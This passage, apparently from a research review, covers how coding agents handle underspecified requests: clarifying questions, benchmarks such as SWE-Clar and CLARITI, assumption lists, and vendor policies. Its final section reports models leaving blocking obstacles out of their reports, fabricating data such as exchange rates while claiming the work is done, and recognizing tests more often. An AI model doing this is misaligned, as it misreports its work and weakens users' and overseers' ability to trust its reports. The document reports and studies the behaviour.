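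5. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers questions about what the software should do. There are 512 of these across the 100 jobs, and each answer earns one point if correct, half a point if incomplete and none if wrong.

Steps 4 and 5 run separately because the exam questions could otherwise give the agent hints about what to build. These are the scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

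| Model | Jobs passed | Score on questions about requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% (58–76) | 87.5% (85.0–90.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% (53–72) | 84.0% (80.9–86.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (50–69) | 84.3% (81.0–87.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% (47–67) | 78.1% (74.9–81.3) |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% (45–64) | 81.3% (77.9–84.7) |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% (44–64) | 76.8% (73.3–80.2) |
| Kimi K3 | 49% (39–59) | 76.9% (73.4–80.3) |
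| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% (39–59) | 71.8% (68.6–74.9) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% (30–49) | 73.2% (68.9–77.3) |

The intervals for the leading models overlap, so their order is uncertain. Even Astra failed a third of the jobs, although it passed the tests for 88.5% of the requirements. With about five requirements per job, about 54% of jobs would pass if failures were independent (0.885⁵). The actual pass rate is higher because failures cluster in the same jobs.

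To measure how much the questions helped, the researchers also ran the two cheapest models without a client and with the full requirements:

| Jobs passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No client to ask | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking raised Luna's success rate by 43 percentage points (95% interval 33 to 53) and Flash's by 34 (25 to 43). Providing the full requirements added another 26 points for Luna (14 to 37) and 32 for Flash (20 to 43). Given the full requirements, Luna did at least as well as Astra did after asking, though Astra cost about 50 times as much per job in the main test.

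The gain from asking is so large partly because the acceptance tests require particular commands and field names. The agents were instructed to ask about such details, so some of the 43-point gain comes from learning names and formats, as in the pylint task. A human client trying out the finished program might not care about all of these names and formats.

The agents also stopped asking questions early. They had no limit on questions, but by the time they finished, the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model. The agents inferred many of the others correctly or got them from partial answers.

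### Failures after a correct answer

Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents answered 3–6% of the exam questions about it wrongly and another 2–15% incompletely.

In other cases, the agent understood the requirement but wrote code that broke it. This happened with 6–8% of all requirements for each model. In one job, Luna correctly stated that the program should raise an error for malformed data and return an empty result for a valid but empty history. But its code first converted any input into a list, so the program turned an empty dictionary, which is the wrong type, into an empty list and accepted it as a valid empty history.

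Agents still did better on the requirements they understood. Their code passed the tests for 86–91% of the requirements they had explained correctly, compared with 34–68% of those they had explained incorrectly.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, found a similar gap between learning the requirements and meeting them. Agents had to build whole projects from vague requests and could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. Across 480 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer tests.

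In a smaller trial, the researchers gave the models every available answer at the start, in a question-and-answer list attached to the vague request. Four of the six models still did worse than when they were given one complete, organized document. An agent may therefore do better if it turns the answers into a specification before it starts coding.

The timing of the questions can matter too. When Li and colleagues let Luna and Flash keep asking questions while they wrote the code, success fell from 49% to 26% for Luna and from 39% to 13% for Flash. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The agents may also have put off some questions and never returned to them. Both models are cheap, and stronger models may cope better with answers that arrive while they are coding.

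### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes up the user's time even if the agent would have guessed correctly. Suppose a guess is wrong one time in five and fixing a wrong guess takes 30 minutes. Guessing then costs 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, so a question that takes two minutes to answer is cheaper. In general, asking pays if

p × r > q

where p is the chance of a wrong guess, r is the time needed to fix it and q is the time the question takes. With these times, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 7%.

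This assumes that the user can answer. If only one question in three gets a useful answer, each question saves two minutes on average, the same amount of time it takes. Asking also takes longer if the agent has to wait for the user to return. But an unnoticed mistake can waste far more than 30 minutes, because later work builds on it, as in the chains of requests that Cuadron and Gupta studied.

It makes sense for an agent to search the repository first, since that takes none of the user's time. If a choice is easy to reverse, the agent can state its assumption and carry on. On a job worth thousands of dollars, though, a wrong guess may take days to fix. By this reasoning, the agents in SWE-Clar probably asked too few questions.

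### How often agents ask

*HumanEvalComm* (2024) made HumanEval problems ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, and found that the models of the time mostly wrote code without asking questions. Later models can ask useful questions when a test calls for them. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed goals or technical details from programming problems, or replaced precise terms with vague ones. In multi-turn conversations, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. These averages cover only the details a model recovered, so a model that gave up on the difficult ones could still look quick.

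Some coding agents now also ask during everyday work. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. These were the most common reasons for Claude Code to stop:

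| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first and third reasons, which both involve gaps in the request, account for nearly half of the stops. Users interrupted Claude Code in 5–9% of turns, depending on their experience. In 32% of these interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, so Claude Code sometimes carries on when it could have asked. Claude itself sorted the conversations into these categories, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

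Users don't need to hear about every gap, and an agent that asked about each implementation decision would soon annoy them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

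### Filtering out questions that don't matter

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, developed a method that drops a question if the answer wouldn't change what the program does. For a request to sort a list of numbers, "ascending or descending?" would survive, but "merge sort or quicksort?" would not, because both algorithms produce the same list. The method works like this:

1. A model lists possible questions about the request and writes two plausible answers to each. It keeps going until two rounds in a row bring up nothing new or it reaches a set limit.
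2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour.
3. It drops questions that the request already answers, and has to quote the passage that answers them.
4. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on the first answer and three based on the second, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
5. It keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree on it, so that a bug in a single program doesn't look like a real difference.
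6. It asks the user one question at a time. After each reply, it reconsiders which questions are still necessary.

ClarifyGPT compares repeated attempts at the same request and may ask about a difference caused only by a bug. CONTRA writes programs for both answers to a question, so it can also detect a gap that repeated attempts would miss, provided the model generates that question.

The researchers tested the method on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of 419 underspecified and 80 complete programming tasks that some of them had helped build earlier in the year. Each underspecified task comes with a list of key questions. Every method could ask up to five questions per task, and these are the averages for four models:

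| Method | Questions asked that were key questions | Key questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 42% | 19% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 33% | 24% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

The instructions gave the models the option to ask questions, but when left to decide for themselves, they missed four fifths of the key ones. CONTRA did better on both measures, but the programs hardly improved. With GPT-5.5, the share of key questions asked rose from 15% to 37%, but the share of correct programs only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct programs rose from 56.1% to 57.3%.

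One reason may be that CONTRA checks whether an answer would change the program, but doesn't estimate how likely the model is to guess wrong. If the model's default already matches what the user wants, asking doesn't improve the program. Another reason may be that the tasks come from LiveCodeBench, where models often fail even with complete instructions.

The method takes a lot of computation, since every candidate question that reaches step 4 requires six programs. A lighter version, CONTRA-Flash, checks a question only when it is about to ask it, which cut the number of candidates checked by 66–96%. Question quality stayed about the same for three of the four models but dropped considerably for Gemini.

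### Training a model to ask better questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, whose only job is to write questions about a software issue before another agent starts on the fix. It is based on Qwen3 8B. Judging each set of questions by whether the fix eventually worked would have been too expensive, because a coding agent would have had to attempt the whole task every time. The researchers scored the questions themselves instead, on four measures:

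1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is lower when questions repeat each other or would fit almost any bug report.
3. Answerability is the share of questions whose answers appear in the original, complete issue.
4. Relevance is higher when questions ask for the kinds of information most closely linked to successful fixes.

The reward is the average of the four scores, unless a set of questions does badly on one measure. In that case it gets no reward and is not scored on the later measures. This prevents the model from earning reward for questions that are easy to answer only because the issue already contains the answer.

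For the relevance score, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed information from issues and checked which omissions were associated with failure. Error details, such as an error message, had the strongest link with success, and the expected behaviour had a much weaker one. This does not necessarily conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that the desired behaviour mattered most, because the shortened requests in their study always kept the description of the failure, and desired behaviour was the most valuable addition to that. The ranking by Vijayvargiya and colleagues is also uncertain, because the error ranges overlap.

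They tested CLARITI on 250 shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 played the user, and the same open model wrote all the fixes:

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the success lost by shortening the issues. It solved only three more issues than GPT-5, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. If each question takes two minutes to answer, that would save the user about four minutes per issue.

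An issue about unwanted spaces in PDF files made with the documentation tool Sphinx shows the difference. CLARITI generated requests for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduces the problem and the software versions. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces were explicit characters or "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting system that few people reporting such a bug would know.

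Even so, the simulated user could answer only 37% of CLARITI's questions. A version trained without the answerability score solved just 24.4% of issues, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because that version's questions were answerable almost as often (34%) as those of the version trained with the full reward.

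### How far simulated clients resemble real ones

In some ways, SWE-Clar's client is easier to deal with than a person. It has the complete requirements and replies immediately, and its requirements never change, because the researchers used the final version of any that the real client had revised. The second model, which checks the client's answers, corrected many mistakes. It sent back the first drafts of 561 of the 4,418 answers, and about 300 of those drafts were wrong.

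In other ways, the simulated client is less helpful. It is instructed to answer only what the agent asks, and if the agent requests all the requirements at once, the client asks which part the agent wants to discuss. A real client might mention a related rule without prompting, or send a document that covers everything. The agents obtained 34–54% of the hidden requirements here, and might have obtained more from real clients.

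The recorded Upwork conversations give some support for asking early. Of the requirements that clients revealed after the initial request, 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that can ask only before it starts coding might miss the rest.

The user in ICAE-Bench is more limited, because it can only choose from prepared answers. Between 20% and 29% of the agents' questions matched no prepared answer and got a stock reply, though a person might have known the answer. CLARITI's simulated user can answer only from the original issue. A developer who reported the bug could run a command and send the output, so some of the questions counted as unanswerable may have been reasonable.

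Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 ClarEval requests sounded compared with real Stack Overflow questions. The scores were close, at 4.12 and 4.25 out of 5. The ratings suggest that the requests are worded realistically, but they don't test whether a person would reply as the scripted user does. Li, Wang and colleagues didn't compare SWE-Clar's simulated client with real ones, so the benefit of asking real clients could be smaller or larger than the 43 points they measured for Luna.

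## Having the model state its assumptions: a research tool and the rules model makers set

A clarifying question helps only if someone is there to answer it, and the user has to answer before seeing any code. A model can instead write the code first and list its assumptions. Decide-Then-Answer does something similar for databases by running a query for each interpretation, but most programs involve too many choices for a model to write every version.

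Wu built AssumptionMiner to produce such lists. Its main example is a request to "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." A session token is a piece of text that shows the system, on each later request, that the user has already logged in. The generated code has fewer than a dozen lines and makes at least five choices that the request leaves open:

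| What the code does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Stores passwords as MD5 hashes, a weak form of scrambling | Someone who steals the hashes can test guesses very quickly |
| Uses a random ID as the token, with no signature or expiry date | A stolen token works for as long as the session exists |
| Keeps sessions in the program's memory | A restart logs everyone out |
| Raises a general error after three failed attempts | Other code can't easily tell a lockout from a crash |
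| Searches the records one at a time | Logins slow down as the number of users grows |

These choices also affect each other. Because the sessions are in memory, every restart cancels all tokens, which limits the harm from a stolen one. If the user moves the sessions to a database and changes nothing else, a stolen token could work indefinitely.

### From code to list and back

AssumptionMiner works like this:

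1. A model writes the code.
2. A second call gives a model the request and the finished code. The instructions are to find every design decision that the request doesn't require and name a realistic alternative to each.
3. The model returns a record for each decision, with a description, a category, the alternatives, a likely reason for the choice, a confidence score and a severity rating.
4. Software links each record to lines of code. It searches for words from the record in suitable parts of the program, such as the error-handling code for an assumption about errors, and narrows the result to the smallest section that contains the matches.
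5. The user sees the records as red, amber or green cards, depending on severity. Pointing at a card highlights its lines.
6. If the user edits a description or picks an alternative, a model rewrites the linked lines. It sees the old and new descriptions and five lines of code on either side, and the rest of the program stays the same.

In the login example, the user could accept four of the assumptions and change MD5 to bcrypt, a method designed for storing passwords.

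In the published procedure, a separate call extracts the list from finished code, although Wu describes the code and the list as products of a single generation step. The list is therefore a model's interpretation of the program, and the reason given for each choice is a guess. However, the separate call can find choices the first model made without considering any alternative, and it works on code from any source.

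### How much of the list is right

To measure the extraction step, Wu compared each model's lists with the 676 assumptions that GPT-4o had found in the 180 tasks. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed assumptions that match the reference) and recall (the share of reference assumptions that the list contains):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. Under the looser scoring rule, a listed assumption matches one in the reference if the two are in the same category. Under the stricter rule, their descriptions must also be close enough in meaning to suggest the same decision.

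| Source of the list | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the code | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek and the larger Qwen combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

GPT-4o has the highest scores, but it also wrote the reference lists. The best independent result comes from the two open models combined.

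The looser F1 score of 0.816 doesn't show that the tool can tell one program's assumptions from another's. Four of the six categories each appear in 75–86% of the tasks, so a program could score about as well without reading any code. If it listed one assumption from each of these four categories for every task, it would make 720 entries, and about 572 of them would match. That gives a precision of 79%, a recall of 85% and an F1 of about 0.82.

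The stricter score of 0.662 is more informative. The combined models listed 689 assumptions, so about 450 of them named the same decision as the reference. For an average task with 3.8 assumptions, the list contains about 2.5 of them, misses more than one, and adds more than one that matches nothing. Some of the extra entries may be real assumptions that GPT-4o missed. The matching is also imprecise, since the similarity threshold agreed with human judgment on only 24 of 30 sample pairs.

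The models did worst on security, although the benchmark has only five security assumptions. The larger Qwen model listed seven, and only three matched, even under the looser rule. In one example of an invented assumption, the list says that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code contains no expiry. An error like this could be worse than leaving the assumption out, because a user who had worried about stolen tokens might stop checking. The models also missed assumptions with few verbal clues. For example, the line `users = {}` keeps all the accounts in memory but does not mention storage.

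All of these models are old, and newer ones would probably produce better lists. The prompt may matter too. In a preliminary test on the 30 tasks written for the study, the two-part prompt (reason about the decisions, then write the records) scored 0.59, while asking for a list of assumptions scored 0.41. Asking for clarifying questions scored 0.37, because the model raised choices that might matter instead of those the code had made. The test measured only overlap with the reference lists, so it doesn't show that the questions would be less useful to someone who hadn't started coding.

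### Changing one assumption

Wu also tested what happens when a user changes an assumption. For each task, Wu swapped the assumption with the highest severity rating for its first listed alternative and had GPT-4o revise the code. Wu measured the change as the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer version.

| Method | Amount of change | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the request and start again | 0.574 | 100% |
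| Regenerate the whole function | 0.549 | 100% |
| Give the model all the code and ask for the edit | 0.306 | 100% |
| AssumptionMiner | 0.244 | 83.3% |

AssumptionMiner changed the least code but broke one program in six. Most of these failures occurred because a change to one part of the program made another part invalid.

The switch from MD5 to bcrypt shows how this can happen. MD5 always turns the same password into the same hash, so a program can hash what the user types and compare it with the stored hash. Bcrypt mixes in random data, so two hashes of the same password normally differ, and the program has to use bcrypt's checking function instead. If the tool rewrites the line that creates the hash but not the line that compares hashes, nobody can log in.

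That faulty program would still pass the test, which checked only whether Python could parse the revised code, not whether the program worked or followed the new assumption. Making few changes isn't necessarily good either, since a tool that changed nothing would get the best possible score, zero, and never break a program. By those measures, asking the model to edit the code in place looks safer. Wu suggests rechecking the other assumptions after every edit, but hasn't tested this.

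The tool was also weak at linking assumptions to code. On the 109 assumptions that people had checked, its standard method found roughly the right lines 57% of the time, compared with 61% for a simple keyword search and 64% when a language model found the lines. A user who clicks on a card will therefore often see the wrong lines highlighted, or too many.

### Whether anyone reads the list

Wu didn't test whether developers read the lists or make better decisions with them, and left this to future studies. The nearest evidence, which is indirect, comes from the interruptions that Anthropic recorded in Claude Code. These suggest that some users notice and correct wrong guesses, but those users may have been watching the agent's actions rather than reading a summary.

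The length of the list is an obstacle. The programs in the benchmark average 10.7 lines and 3.8 assumptions, or about one assumption for every three lines. At that rate, a 300-line change would come with a list of more than 100. Longer programs probably have fewer assumptions per line, because short exercises consist largely of input checks and return values, but the list would still be long. Sorting by severity could help if the ratings were reliable, but the model assigns them and the evaluation doesn't check them.

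Whether users notice a wrong guess largely determines when a list is better than a question. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that answering a question takes two minutes and fixing an unnoticed mistake takes 30. Suppose also that reading one item on a list takes ten seconds, that the user notices half of the wrong guesses, and that fixing one of those immediately takes five minutes. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong, these are the average costs in minutes:

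| Response to the gap | Formula | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 30p | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Guess and list it | 0.17 + 17.5p | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With these invented numbers, listing assumptions is the best option when the chance of a wrong guess is between about 1% and 10%. If the user noticed every wrong guess, listing would be better than asking until that chance reached about 37%. If the user ignored the list, listing would be no better than guessing without saying so.

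Some coding agents have a planning mode, in which they read the project and propose a plan before changing any files. A user who spots a wrong assumption in the plan can correct it before the agent writes any code. But a plan is less likely to mention small choices that come up only during coding, such as what a function returns for an empty list.

A list of assumptions also can't replace good defaults. Few people who ask for a login system want MD5, and someone who has never heard of it may not realize that it needs changing. The model should use a secure method without being told. The list is better suited to choices that depend on what the user is building, such as whether sessions should survive a restart.

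### OpenAI's rules on proceeding and asking

OpenAI's rules for its models include both stating assumptions and asking questions. These rules are in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default behaviour "ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to Mowshowitz's AI newsletter post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The February 2025 version had a broader rule, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

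This rule is a guideline, an instruction that OpenAI lets users and developers override. A company that runs a model overnight, when nobody is available to answer, can tell it not to ask questions. Users can also override the rule without thinking about it, for example by asking for code with no explanation, as in the DevIntent prompts.

Under the October 2025 version, a model acting on a user's behalf should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). This is meant to prevent mistakes such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Moving the files into folders would also rest on an assumption, but the user could easily move them back.

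OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a more detailed policy. According to OpenAI, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

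Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI's description of Astra goes further by stating what the model should do when nobody answers, but it doesn't explain how the model should judge which decisions are consequential. In the login example, the search method is probably routine, since a developer can replace it later without affecting users. Token expiry seems more consequential, but a developer building a quick demonstration might not want the agent to stop and ask about it.

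Asking while working also has risks, and it lowered the success of two cheaper models in SWE-Clar. OpenAI's policy limits the problem by having the model continue only with work that doesn't depend on the reply, but the model has to be able to tell which work that is. For example, an agent could easily treat the missing expiry date in the login code and the move to database sessions as independent choices, even though the missing date became more serious only when the sessions moved.

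### Obstacles left out of the agent's report

An agent can also fail to mention a problem it has plainly run into. Suppose a user asks for a currency converter that reads exchange rates from a file, and the file is missing. If the agent makes up rates and reports that the converter is finished, it has made a silent assumption. This should be easier to report than a choice between two readings of a request, because it follows an obvious event, such as an error message.

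OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the company's two latest models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the release, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists these omissions among the main points of the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

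In a headline, the news site The New Stack described GPT-6.2 Astra as "twice as likely to hide coding failures." Owen (2026) quotes the headline in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* and points out that it doesn't name the model used for comparison. It was probably GPT-6 Astra, the comparison in OpenAI's other alignment results. Readers also need the starting rate to judge the increase, because going from 1% to 2% would matter much less to users than going from 30% to 60%.

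OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company seems to regard such omissions as more than careless reporting. An earlier system card from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section with the same name, after one on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

The tests may underestimate the problem in everyday use, because a model that recognizes a test might report obstacles more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. According to Mowshowitz, the system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested.

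One of Mowshowitz's later posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It says Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. If graders prefer reports that sound finished, training could teach a model to leave obstacles out of them. That would fit the test results, but they don't establish the cause. The post is one commentator's assessment, based partly on users' early reactions.

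OpenAI says it added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. People who use the models through other software may not benefit unless its developers add similar instructions.

Instructions to report assumptions were less effective in the database experiment by Xu and colleagues, where the models often did not mention the open choice. The type of gap may explain the difference. An agent that can't open a file has already run into the problem, so an instruction can prompt it to include the problem in its report. A model that counts attendance records instead of people may never have detected the other reading, in which case it can't report that it made a choice.

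AssumptionMiner's second call could help with both, because it reads the code instead of relying on the first model's report. In the currency example, it could find the made-up exchange rates in the program. But it would miss an obstacle that leaves no trace in the code, such as tests the agent couldn't run.
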